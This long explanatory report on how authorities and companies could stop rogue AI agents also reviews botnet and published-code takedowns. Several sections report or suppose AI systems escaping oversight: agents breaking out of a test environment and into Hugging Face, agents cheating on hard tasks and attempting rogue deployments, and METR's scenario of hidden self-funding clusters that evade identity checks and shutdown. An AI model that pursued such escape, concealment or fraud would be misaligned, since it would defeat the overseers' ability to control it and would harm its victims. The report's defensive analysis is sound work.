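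Most of this chronology depends on OpenAI's own account. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that investors take the company's stories about dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful. That is a reason to be careful with its descriptions of what the agents could do. The dates are easier to trust because several of them embarrass OpenAI, and because Hugging Face had described the break-in before either company knew who was behind it.

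The headline's "broke free from human control" accurately describes what the agents did but misleadingly suggests that nobody could stop them. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration, and says that the first two have happened while the others remain hypothetical. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They did not fully escape, because every step they took still depended on OpenAI's machines. A fully escaped agent would, at a minimum, keep running after its developer had switched off all of the developer's own hardware.

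Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. If the attackers had also been using GLM-5.2, on servers rented from several companies, Hugging Face could have expelled them in the same way. But the developer of GLM-5.2 could not have ended the attack as OpenAI did on 20 July. The operator, if anyone could find them, or the companies renting out the servers would have had to end it.

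## Stopping agents through compute, networks, accounts and money

When neither the developer nor the operator can or will stop an agent, someone else has to cut off something it depends on. Without the developer's help, a cloud company can turn off the agent's server, an internet provider can disconnect it, an email company can close the agent's mailbox, and a bank can freeze the money that pays for these services.

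| Lever | Who holds it | Usual basis for acting | How fast it works | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cloud company, data-centre owner, owner of a home machine | Rental contract, ownership, search warrant | Seconds or minutes; days or weeks if police need a warrant | Copies on other machines, saved weights and notes |
| Network | Internet provider, hosting firm, domain registrar | Terms of service, registrar's contract, court order | Minutes for a connection, up to a day or two for a domain | The process, and any work it can do offline |
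| Accounts | Cloud, email, code-hosting and model companies | Terms of service | Seconds to about an hour | Open-weight inference, accounts elsewhere |
| Money | Card issuers, banks, exchanges, stablecoin issuers | Contract, fraud and sanctions law, court order | Minutes to freeze funds, but days to months before hardware stops | Everything already paid for |

The times in the table run from the moment someone decides to act. Reaching that decision often takes much longer.

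### Compute

Turning off the machine is the most direct way to stop an agent, and if the machine is rented, the contract usually lets the provider do it. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, for example, lets the company suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's activity poses a security risk, may be fraudulent or could expose Amazon to liability. The ticket reseller has presumably accepted similar terms, so the company that rents him an A100 doesn't need a court order to shut it down. An employee can do that in under a minute and block him from renting another there.

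A data-centre owner may know much less about the agent. Many data centres rent out space to other companies, which install their own servers and pay for power, cooling and a network connection. The owner can cut off a tenant that breaks the contract but usually can't inspect its machines. One company may own the GPUs, another may rent them out by the hour, and a third may resell those hours under its own brand, so a complaint to the building's owner could take days to reach someone who can identify the right server. The owner could act sooner by cutting power to the whole rack, but that would also stop the work of every other customer on it.

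A machine at home has no hosting company that can shut it off. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. If the machine's owner is also the agent's operator and won't turn it off, the police will generally need a warrant to enter and seize it. A warrant requires evidence of a crime, which can take days or weeks to gather. If the machine belongs to someone else, such as a parent or an employer, that person can unplug it once somebody explains the problem. The owner of a hacked machine would usually be willing to do the same.

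### Networks

Within minutes, internet providers can disconnect a customer who breaks their terms of service, and hosting firms can block traffic to and from a particular server. An agent that uses a hosted model then stops at its next step. An agent that uses an open-weight model loses only its contact with the outside, and may resume its work as soon as the connection returns.

Domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, have less power to stop an agent. A registrar can suspend a domain so that the name no longer leads to the server. Other computers may store the server's numeric address for a day or two, and anyone who knows that address can still reach the server. Suspension would take down the reseller's ticket shop, but his agent could keep answering customers from a mailbox at an ordinary email company. Many agents don't need a domain, because they contact other computers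 and nobody has to find them.

Registrars' duties are also narrow. Since April 2024 their contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, have required them to act promptly on good evidence of phishing, malware, botnets and a few related abuses. A shop that takes money for tickets it doesn't have may not fit any of those categories. The registrar could still suspend the shop's domain under its own terms, but its ICANN contract would not require it to.

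### Accounts

An account provider can act without knowing where an agent is running. If the email company closes the reseller's mailbox, the agent loses contact with its customers. Code-hosting companies can remove the repository an agent fetches its software or notes from, and cloud companies can close the account it uses to rent servers. Closing an account usually takes seconds, although software that has already logged in may have a temporary pass that keeps working for up to an hour or so.

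For agents that run on hosted models, the most important account is the one that gives access to the model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them, and each ban took effect quickly, but it took ten days to find out how far the operation went. The bans ended the group's use of Claude through those accounts, but its members could still try another model.

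Closing an account has a more lasting effect if the operator can't easily open another. Anthropic changed its privacy policy this summer so that it can ask some users for a passport or driver's licence and a selfie. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the company said this would apply to a small group whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, as part of an appeals process. A customer flagged by mistake can pass this check in a few minutes. An agent with no human behind it would have to forge the ID and selfie or persuade someone to help.

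The check doesn't affect an agent running Qwen on its own server, which has no model account for anyone to close.

### Money

Cutting off an operator's money is a slow way to stop agents because operators often pay for hardware in advance. At $1–2 an hour, an A100 costs $24–48 a day, so an operator with $10,000 of credit at a cloud company could run one for roughly seven to fourteen months after his bank closed his account. If he pays monthly by card, the cloud company will find out when the next payment fails, and may then give him time to pay.

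Cutting off the agent's income can be quicker. When the reseller's customers dispute their card payments, his payment processor can withhold what it owes him and end his contract. It can also add him for five years to Mastercard's list of terminated merchants, which other processors check before they take on a new business. He would still be on the list if he switched to another server or model, so the listing is harder to get around than the loss of one machine.

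Banks can freeze a transfer if they hear about it in time. In 2024, the FBI's recovery team tried to stop 3,020 fraudulent payments worth about $848 million and froze about $562 million, or 66%. The share for all fraud would be much lower, because in these cases a victim had noticed and reported the fraud while the money could still be frozen.

Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze, but how hard depends on the currency. Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it at its owner's own address, although an exchange can freeze bitcoin that a customer keeps with it. A stablecoin is a token that a company issues and promises to redeem, usually for a dollar. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, controls the program that records who owns the tokens, so it can blacklist an address and stop the tokens there from moving. It can also destroy those tokens and issue replacements to a victim.

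Tether said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its stablecoin USDT over links to crime, most of it since 2023. Circle, which issues the second-largest stablecoin, freezes far less. The analytics firm AMLBot counted $109 million frozen by Circle at 372 addresses from 2023 to 2025, compared with about $3.3 billion frozen by Tether at 7,268 addresses. Circle generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing. The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, will require the issuers it covers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens under a lawful order.

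Even a quick freeze can come too late. AMLBot reported in 2025 that owners had moved about $78 million of USDT after Tether began the process of freezing their addresses but before the freezes took effect. In a larger case, in February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, mostly in ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that about 4% of the money was frozen and 28% had become untraceable. Investigators could still trace the other 68%, about $1 billion, but had not been able to stop it.

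### What has to happen before anyone can act

All four methods work only if someone notices the instance and locates it, or at least the account or funds it uses. That person, or someone they can persuade, must also have the authority to cut it off and be willing to do so.

**Noticing** an agent is easiest when it harms people who complain, as the reseller's customers will within weeks. An agent that quietly does paid work or waits for instructions may give nobody a reason to look. A cloud company can see that a customer's GPU is busy, but so are most customers' GPUs, and cloud companies generally avoid reading what customers store and run.

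**Locating** an ordinary server takes minutes. Each internet message carries a numeric address, public registers show which company holds that address, and the company's records show which customer was using it. The search takes longer if the traffic passes through intermediaries, because investigators have to ask each one in turn and some keep no records. Tracing a home connection usually requires a legal demand to the internet provider.

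**Authority** to stop an agent may come from a contract, ownership or a court. A contract works across borders, since a host in Finland can suspend a customer in Brazil without asking either government. Courts are slower. A White House review group found in 2013 that foreign governments' formal requests to the United States for evidence took about ten months on average. There may also be no legal basis for an order. If an agent pays for its server and breaks no law, the police have no grounds to seize the server, even if the agent is worrying, perhaps because nobody knows who started it.

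A host's **willingness** to suspend a customer depends mostly on commercial considerations. The host loses revenue and risks a dispute if it has made a mistake. A few hosts advertise that they ignore complaints. Governments can put pressure on those hosts through the hosts' suppliers and banks, as the US Treasury did in July 2025 when it sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company that it accused of serving ransomware gangs.

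Having several ways to stop an agent helps with the last three conditions more than with the first. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone notices an agent, and that each company they then contact has separate 80% chances of locating its part of the operation, having the authority to act and being willing to act. One company would stop the agent about 41% of the time. If three companies could each stop it independently, the chance would rise to about 71%. More companies could not raise it above 80%, because none would act on an agent nobody had noticed.

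#### When the operator is unknown or absent

If investigators know who the operator is, they can often skip most of this by telling him to turn the agent off. If they don't, they have to trace the agent's activity back to its machine. A court can't easily order an unnamed person to do something, but it can order a company to close a particular account or hand over a particular server. The host can still act under its contract with the customer, and a false name on the account is itself usually a reason to close it.

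If the operator is unknown and nobody answers the host's emails, the host can't check whether the complaint is a mistake, so a cautious host may wait. But the host may also be more willing to suspend service because nobody will dispute it.

How hard it is to stop an agent also depends on whether its operator is hiding or gone. An operator in hiding can still pay the bills, replace closed accounts and relaunch the agent elsewhere. If the operator has died or lost interest, nobody will do these things unless the agent does them itself. Today's ordinary agents therefore usually stop when the payment card expires, even if nobody has noticed them. An absent operator becomes a serious obstacle only if the agent can earn money, rent hardware and set up replacements on its own.

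### METR's argument that hidden clusters would survive

METR, a US nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, examined that possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, November 2024). The paper remains the main statement of the view that authorities could not practically shut down capable agents that had spread out and hidden.

METR's scenario begins when a model's weights become available through theft, publication or the model's own escape. Agents running on the model then earn money, buy more hardware and use it to run more agents. METR looked for a reliable way to halt this growth and did not find one.

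They considered whether agents could earn income through business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. They estimated that agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That assumes a much larger market than US crime reports show. Victims reported losses of about $2.8 billion to the FBI in 2024, 5% of which is $140 million, though many victims don't report and many live outside the US. The agents would also have to keep the money, and banks freeze a large share of the payments that victims report quickly.

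METR also expected agents to be able to get hardware. Agents are not legal persons, so they can't sign rental contracts themselves, but METR thought they could get past basic identity checks by acting through companies. They could also buy gaming cards from shops. METR estimated that gaming cards made up about 10% of the world's computing power for inference at the time.

The argument about shutdown is mainly about location. The agents would run many small clusters in different places instead of one large data centre. Each cluster would have its own accounts and no obvious link to the others, so finding one would reveal little about the rest. After talking to specialists, the authors concluded that agents who competently used existing anonymity methods could probably hide most of their clusters. Hosts, internet providers and banks could still cut off customers, but they wouldn't know which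 customers were the agents.

The authors considered populations of agents doing the work of thousands or even millions of people, but disagreed about how likely agents were to reach that scale. Their argument that the clusters would be hard to find does not depend on such numbers. A dozen well-hidden clusters could also survive, although they would do far less harm than a million.

Much depends on how competently the agents operate. OpenAI's agents were good at breaking into systems in July, but staying hidden for months while renting hardware, paying bills and dealing with strangers is a different task. One mistake can expose a cluster, although defenders may not recognise the mistake, just as OpenAI's staff missed several early signs.

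#### Whether paying for compute is easy to stop

People on an AI safety forum had debated much of this several months earlier. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that a model that could copy itself, support itself and adapt to countermeasures would be practically impossible to eradicate. He said that restarting every server at Amazon and its competitors would not be enough, because people could relaunch the model from their own copies and agents could lie dormant on private computers. He suggested testing whether growth was possible by asking whether an agent could reliably earn as much per hour as its GPU costs, for example one dollar.

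One commenter replying to Segerie argued that the scenario was not a major threat. The commenter expected such agents to operate on the fringes of society, under constant pursuit. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. Once they were spending serious money, they would also have to deceive the police and everyone they did business with. The commenter later added that more agents would be easier to detect, and that although crime might be hard to prevent, it was relatively easy to stop agents from paying for compute.

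Large models are harder to run unnoticed because they cost more. At the rental prices in the Palisade study, Qwen3.6-27B costs less than $50 a day to run. The top open models, at about a terabyte, would need around sixteen H100s, which cost roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a day. Another participant in the debate described a hypothetical ten-terabyte model spread across twenty servers, each with eight H100s. It would cost about $10,000 to $15,000 a day, and the participant estimated that ordinary data-centre connections between the servers would be barely fast enough. A provider receiving that much money every day would probably assign a salesperson to the customer, who would know it by name.

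A different commenter argued that competition would make it hard for a fugitive agent to keep earning an honest income. If ordinary companies run similar agents for profit, they will push the price of the agents' work down towards the cost of the hardware. A fugitive agent would have higher costs than those companies and could not undercut them for long. It would then need to turn to crime or find free hardware, and either would give more people a reason to look for it.

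The main answer to the claim about payment was that a huge number of GPUs were untracked, and people could buy or rent them in many places with almost no identity checks. One participant said he had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without an identity check. Agents could also recruit people to buy hardware for them. Even under strict controls, small clusters could run in ordinary offices. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, close to the draw of a fast home charger for an electric car, so it would not stand out on a city's power grid. The person making this argument compared the agents to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived large efforts to eliminate them.

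However, the same person did not expect fugitive agents to get even 5% of the world's GPUs, and thought that governments could shut them out of most of the supply and tighten control over time. The person claimed only that agents of about human ability might be difficult to shut down *completely*, even with a concerted effort.

Both sides expect pressure on compute to keep the population of agents small, but they disagree about whether it could reach zero and how much a small remainder would matter. A 95% reduction would be a great success to someone worried about ticket fraud, but only a delay to someone who thinks a single surviving cluster could improve itself and spread again. One participant in the debate raised an intermediate concern, that powerful AIs at large might make a serious attempt to slow AI development about 20% less likely to work.

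#### What has changed since 2024

The agents have become much more capable. If they can copy themselves to hacked machines, as in Palisade's experiments, they can avoid paying for compute. Identity checks seem to have remained more effective, but the evidence that models can't reliably pass them is a year old. In METR's scenario, agents can also use companies and human helpers, which a test of the model alone would not capture.

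METR has also studied agents inside AI companies. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set a goal of producing the first comprehensive assessments of near-term risk from loss of control across the industry. In May 2026, METR reported on whether models could start "rogue deployments" in the companies that develop them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a model might try this because training rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, and more computing power often helps. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

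This shift fits the forum commenter's view that models deployed on sensitive work by their own developers are more worrying than escaped ones. A rogue deployment inside a company would be much easier to stop than the hidden clusters METR described, because the company owns the hardware, the network and the accounts. The company would still have to notice the deployment, which took weeks in OpenAI's case this summer.

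### What providers must know about customers who rent chips

How easy it is to stop payments for compute depends partly on what cloud companies know about their customers. "Know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, but no equivalent federal rule covers everyone who rents a server in the United States.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for US cloud companies and their foreign resellers. According to National Law Review, it would have required them to set up written programmes for identifying customers, and to report known cases of foreigners training large models that could help in cyberattacks. It would also have let the department restrict particular foreign persons, or people in particular places, from using US cloud services. The rule would therefore have provided a way to cut off existing customers as well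 as check new ones at sign-up.

The identity checks were for foreign customers, though a company would have had to question every customer to find out who was foreign. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025. According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned on 8 December to renew his call for the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI on their systems and report suspicious behaviour. Microsoft presumably checks many of its customers already, so a mandate would probably cost its smaller competitors more.

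The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), Gottheimer said that companies needed "legal clarity" to do this. The bill could make companies more willing to report, since they might otherwise fear breaking their promises to customers, but it would not require unwilling companies to look for misuse.

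#### The rule of November 2026

The rules that have taken effect are export controls meant to keep China from using advanced American chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department made it easier to get a licence to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but attached conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that an applicant must describe how the buyer will check its customers and keep forbidden users from accessing the chips remotely. The applicant must also list the intended remote users in China and several other countries.

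A broader rule followed on 19 November. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the new rule narrows that exemption considerably but doesn't end it. BIS (2026) said it wanted to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

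The rule requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centres serving companies in the listed countries must identify their end users.

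"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800 and an A100 about 5,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s, counted across all linked data centres. The ticket reseller's agent uses one A100. Even the ten-terabyte model from the forum debate, on 160 H100s, would reach about a fifth of the threshold.

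The rule would also miss most fugitive agents because it applies based on where a company has its headquarters. It would not cover an agent that rented through a company in Portugal, however much capacity the agent rented. The rule may still help indirectly, because a data centre in Malaysia that has to show how much capacity it provides to Chinese companies needs to identify all its large customers. Those records would be useful to anyone trying to trace an agent there.

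The same rule formally abolished an export classification for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created the classification in January 2025, and it had never applied to published weights. For now, US export policy relies mainly on controlling chips.

Chipmakers can ask cloud companies for more than the law requires. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires some cloud companies to hand over lists of their customers, with the capacity each one needs, before it allocates chips to them. Nvidia has not published the requirement. While its chips are scarce, it can probably get these lists faster than a government could. The lists would show who rents a thousand GPUs but are unlikely to include a customer who rents one by the hour.

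A rule that covered such customers would also have to cover students, hobbyists and small firms. This could be done, since banks check people who deposit much less than a month on an A100 costs. The rule would give the host a name to contact when an agent caused trouble and a way to recognise an operator who came back after a suspension. The host would still have to notice the agent first, and the rule would not affect agents running on a gaming card at home.

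## Published software and running malware: what past takedowns achieved

Published software lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy, even if nobody runs it. Running malware, meaning harmful software operating on machines without their owners' consent, lasts only while those machines execute it. Much of it is of little use to its operators once they lose contact with it. Courts have had little success recalling published code, but police and security companies have shut down running malware many times.

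Three young Americans wrote the Mirai malware in 2016. It infected routers, webcams and video recorders by trying about sixty factory-set combinations of username and password, and each infected device then searched the internet for more devices to infect. Together they formed a botnet, a network of compromised devices that run malware under common direction. Its operators used it to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. On 30 September 2016 one of the three posted the source code on a hacking forum, probably so that having a copy would no longer suggest he had written it.

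By late November, botnets running Mirai held around 600,000 devices, many of them controlled by people who had downloaded the code. One such person, a British man, cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers, and police arrested him in February 2017. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty later that year, but the code stayed in use. In January 2024 the FBI dismantled a botnet of several hundred routers that Russian military intelligence was using for espionage. The botnet ran Moobot, malware derived from Mirai. Another descendant appeared this August. Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, reports that it adds advanced features to the Mirai framework and uses its victims' devices to relay other people's traffic.

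The running copies are much easier to remove. A Mirai infection sits in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it. If the owner keeps the old password, though, another infected device may reinfect it within minutes.

### How defenders take down a botnet

Most botnets have a control server, a computer from which the operator sends orders. The malware usually finds this server through a domain name written into its code. Some botnets are peer-to-peer, so infected machines pass orders to one another and the network doesn't depend on any single server.

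| Method | What defenders do | What stays on infected machines | Against a peer-to-peer botnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing control servers | Take over or switch off the computers that send orders | The malware, waiting for orders | Fails, because there is no central server |
| Redirecting traffic ("sinkholing") | Point the malware's domain names at their own servers | The malware, now contacting the defenders | Fails in its ordinary form, but defenders may be able to falsify the machines' lists of peers |
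| Remote removal | Send a command or update that deletes the malware | Anything else the criminals installed, and often the original security flaw | Works if the malware accepts the defenders' command |
| Patching | Close the flaw that let the malware in | Existing infections, unless someone also removes them | Works, because it doesn't depend on how the machines communicate |

Defenders often combine these methods. In the Moobot operation, the FBI used the malware itself to delete malicious files from the routers, then changed the routers' firewall settings to block remote access. Owners could undo the firewall change with a factory reset, but a router that still had its default password would then be open to infection again.

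### Conficker: a million machines that nobody controlled

Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

Each day, every machine infected with Conficker calculated the same new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them, so defenders had no fixed domain to seize. The author could send new instructions by registering any one of those names, so defenders had to block all 250. Researchers worked out how the malware generated the list, which let them calculate future names. Microsoft, ICANN, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics then formed a group to register or block the names before the author could use them.

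According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, Conficker's author soon released a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April 2009. The defenders had less than three weeks to get help from more than 100 countries. They blocked most of the names, but small mistakes in March had already let the author move nearly a million machines to the new version. This version could also pass updates directly between machines, without using a domain. On 9 April, those machines received a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50–100, and close to a million people bought it.

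The botnet's author eventually abandoned it, but the infections remained. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used records of machines contacting the defenders' servers to follow the clean-up from February 2009 to September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end. Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on how quickly infections declined. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

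Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have thought a neutralised botnet didn't justify contacting customers. That was reasonable for Conficker itself, which could do little without orders, but infected machines were often open to other malware. Some also had GameOver Zeus, which criminals were using to steal bank details.

Whether the Conficker takedown succeeded therefore depends on what the defenders were trying to stop. The Rendon Group reports that they considered their biggest success to be keeping the author from using most of the botnet, and their biggest failure to be leaving the machines infected. Some doubted that a complete clean-up had ever been realistic.

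### Emotet and PlugX: deleting malware from a distance

The operators of Emotet infected computers through email attachments and sold access to other criminals, who installed their own malware. In January 2021, police in several countries took over Emotet's network of several hundred servers around the world. They redirected infected machines to police servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

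Police used Emotet's own update system to cut infected computers off from the malware's operators. According to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, they replaced the malware on some of the servers with a file of their own, which infected computers downloaded at their next scheduled update. Investigators had found about 1.6 million addresses of apparently infected computers over the previous nine and a half months. On 25 April, police had the malware uninstall itself from the machines under their control.

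Emotet came back in November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, were installing Emotet on computers they already controlled. The police file had not removed other malware installed through Emotet, and TrickBot's operators had been among Emotet's customers. Police may therefore have removed Emotet from some of the same computers that later helped it return.

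TrickBot had survived a takedown too. In October 2020, a group of companies shut down 94% of its core servers. By the following May, it was the most common malware family in rankings by Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, who counted more than 140,000 victims in the 11 months after the takedown.

The new Emotet was small at first, but *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports that it was sending infected emails by 15 November. Police had removed nearly every running copy, but the operators still had the code, the skills and a business partner that could supply infected computers. They took about ten months to rebuild, and that delay presumably still greatly benefited the people they would otherwise have attacked.

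PlugX was spyware that researchers link to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that the US government says works for China. One version spread through USB drives. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia gained control of the server address that this version contacted, and found that the malware included a command to delete itself. Sekoia could send that command to infected machines, but this would change strangers' computers in more than 170 countries, so it left the decision to each government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected machines on their networks.

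In the United States, the FBI tested the command to check that it did nothing else, then obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice.

It's hard to know what share of infections that was. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* cites an FBI count of at least 45,000 US internet addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023. That would put the share at 9%, but this could be far too low. As SecurityWeek explains, PlugX didn't give each victim an identifier. A computer whose internet provider regularly changes its address would count many times, while a whole office sharing one address would count once.

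The command also couldn't reach a computer that was switched off or a USB drive in somebody's desk. Security Affairs says the worm cannot be fully eradicated. An infected drive is a stored copy, like a file of weights on a disk, and it can start a new infection when someone plugs it in.

### Kimwolf after the arrests

Kimwolf is the largest of these botnets still in the news. Its operators had run an earlier botnet, Aisuru, since August 2024, and about a year later turned to cheap Android TV boxes. Some of these leave a debugging service open to anyone on the same home network. The operators got into those networks through residential proxy services, which route strangers' traffic through home internet connections.

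Hive Security estimates that the Kimwolf botnet includes more than two million devices, with 1.83 million active at once on 4 December 2025. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* puts the total at more than one million. Some of Kimwolf's methods for flooding websites come from Mirai, according to Hive Security.

Defenders have attacked nearly every part of it:

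- In December 2025, they twice disrupted the domains that led infected devices to the control servers.
- On 2 January 2026, the security company Synthient published the weakness that Kimwolf used to get into home networks. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that this slowed its spread somewhat, but that several other botnets then copied the method and competed for the same devices.
- On 19 March, US authorities, working with Canada and Germany, moved against the servers and domains of Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices in total.
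- In May, Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. He has since been extradited to the United States.

Even so, a new version was running in August. *Kimwolf v7*, a report from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, says the botnet's developers responded to the December takedowns by making infected devices look up their control server in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on the Ethereum blockchain. Thousands of computers hold copies of the blockchain, and no registrar can suspend a name in it. If the lookup fails, the device tries a fixed address on Tor, a network that hides where a server is. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* adds that it's unclear whether the original operators made this version or somebody else is using the name.

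The new design is harder to disrupt than the old one, but it has weak points. A TV box can't store its own copy of the Ethereum blockchain, so it has to send each lookup through a public gateway. Kimwolf lists five of these gateways and tries them in random order. If all five companies refused to look up the botnet's name, its devices would have to fall back on Tor. Unit 42 also traced 22 of the likely control addresses to a single network in Saint Petersburg, but it is difficult to get anyone with authority over that network to act.

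Unit 42 discovered this version on 3 February, before the March seizure, and CyberScoop gives no figure for how many devices now run it. The botnet may be far smaller than it was last December. The seizure and the arrest may have ended most of the attacks without ending Kimwolf.

### Botnets with no central server

Two takedowns this year targeted botnets whose operators had tried to do without a single point of failure.

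Glassworm infected software developers' computers through compromised coding tools. Its operators could reach those computers through the BitTorrent file-sharing network, ordinary rented servers, the titles of Google Calendar events, and notes attached to transactions on the Solana blockchain. According to iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*, earlier reports had suggested that nobody could shut Glassworm down because nobody can delete records from the Solana blockchain.

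At 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026, the security company CrowdStrike, Google and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation disrupted all four channels at once. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) says that leaving any one open would have let the operators recover quickly. Infected machines now contact a CrowdStrike address. The old notes are presumably still on the blockchain, but they no longer help the operators reach those machines.

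Sality first appeared in 2003 and had infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years, according to CyberScoop. It was harder to take down because its machines passed orders to one another, so there was no central server to take over. Each machine kept a list of "super peers", infected computers that others could reach directly over the internet. Every 40 minutes it checked whether those computers were still online, and over time it dropped the ones that didn't respond.

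On 31 August, CrowdStrike used this check to dismantle the botnet. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company's staff joined the network by posing as infected machines, which was possible because Sality accepted any computer that answered correctly. They then caused real super peers to drop off each machine's list and put their own computers in the empty places, starting with the lists on the super peers themselves. Machines behind home routers and firewalls, which CrowdStrike couldn't contact directly, lost their lists when they next checked in. The operation cut off more than 15,000 machines.

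Sality's operator had never fixed the flaw because the malware spread by attaching itself to program files. A new version would have competed with the old one for the same files, splitting the botnet in two. A peer-to-peer botnet whose machines verified each other's identity would be much harder to infiltrate.

CrowdStrike isolated the machines but didn't clean them. Sality checked every program it received for the operator's digital signature, so defenders without his key probably couldn't have used the network to send out a removal tool. Malware that Sality had already installed still works, including a program that replaces a copied cryptocurrency address with the thief's. Nobody has arrested the operator. CyberScoop describes the operation as irrecoverable, but The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* says it isn't clear whether he could rebuild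 the botnet or replace it.

### DeCSS: code that courts could not recall

In these cases, defenders could act against running copies even when they could do nothing about the code. Courts have had much more difficulty suppressing published code.

In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption from films on DVD. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting it. A New York judge ordered the magazine to take the program down and later barred it from linking to other sites that had it. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

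*2600* complied, but people elsewhere kept publishing DeCSS. Opponents of the ruling printed the code on T-shirts, and a mathematician found a prime number whose digits encoded it. In a separate case, a California appeals court lifted an injunction in 2004 because, by the time it was issued, the program had probably spread too widely to count as a trade secret. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice. Popular free video players can now play encrypted DVDs with a library that does a similar job to DeCSS.

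A court could bind the defendants in front of it, but not everyone else who had the DeCSS file. There was also no lasting process to stop, because DeCSS ran on a private computer only for as long as it took to copy a film.

### Tornado Cash: a program with no owner able to stop it

Tornado Cash is harder to classify because it is both published code and running software. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that makes cryptocurrency difficult to trace. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later, the user can withdraw the same amount to a different address by proving mathematically that one of the deposits is theirs, without revealing which one.

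Programs of this kind, called smart contracts, run when someone pays to use them. Every full Ethereum computer stores the program and carries out the same steps, so switching off even a thousand of these computers doesn't stop the others from running it. In May 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change or remove the main pools, so after that they couldn't have stopped Tornado Cash even if a court had ordered them to.

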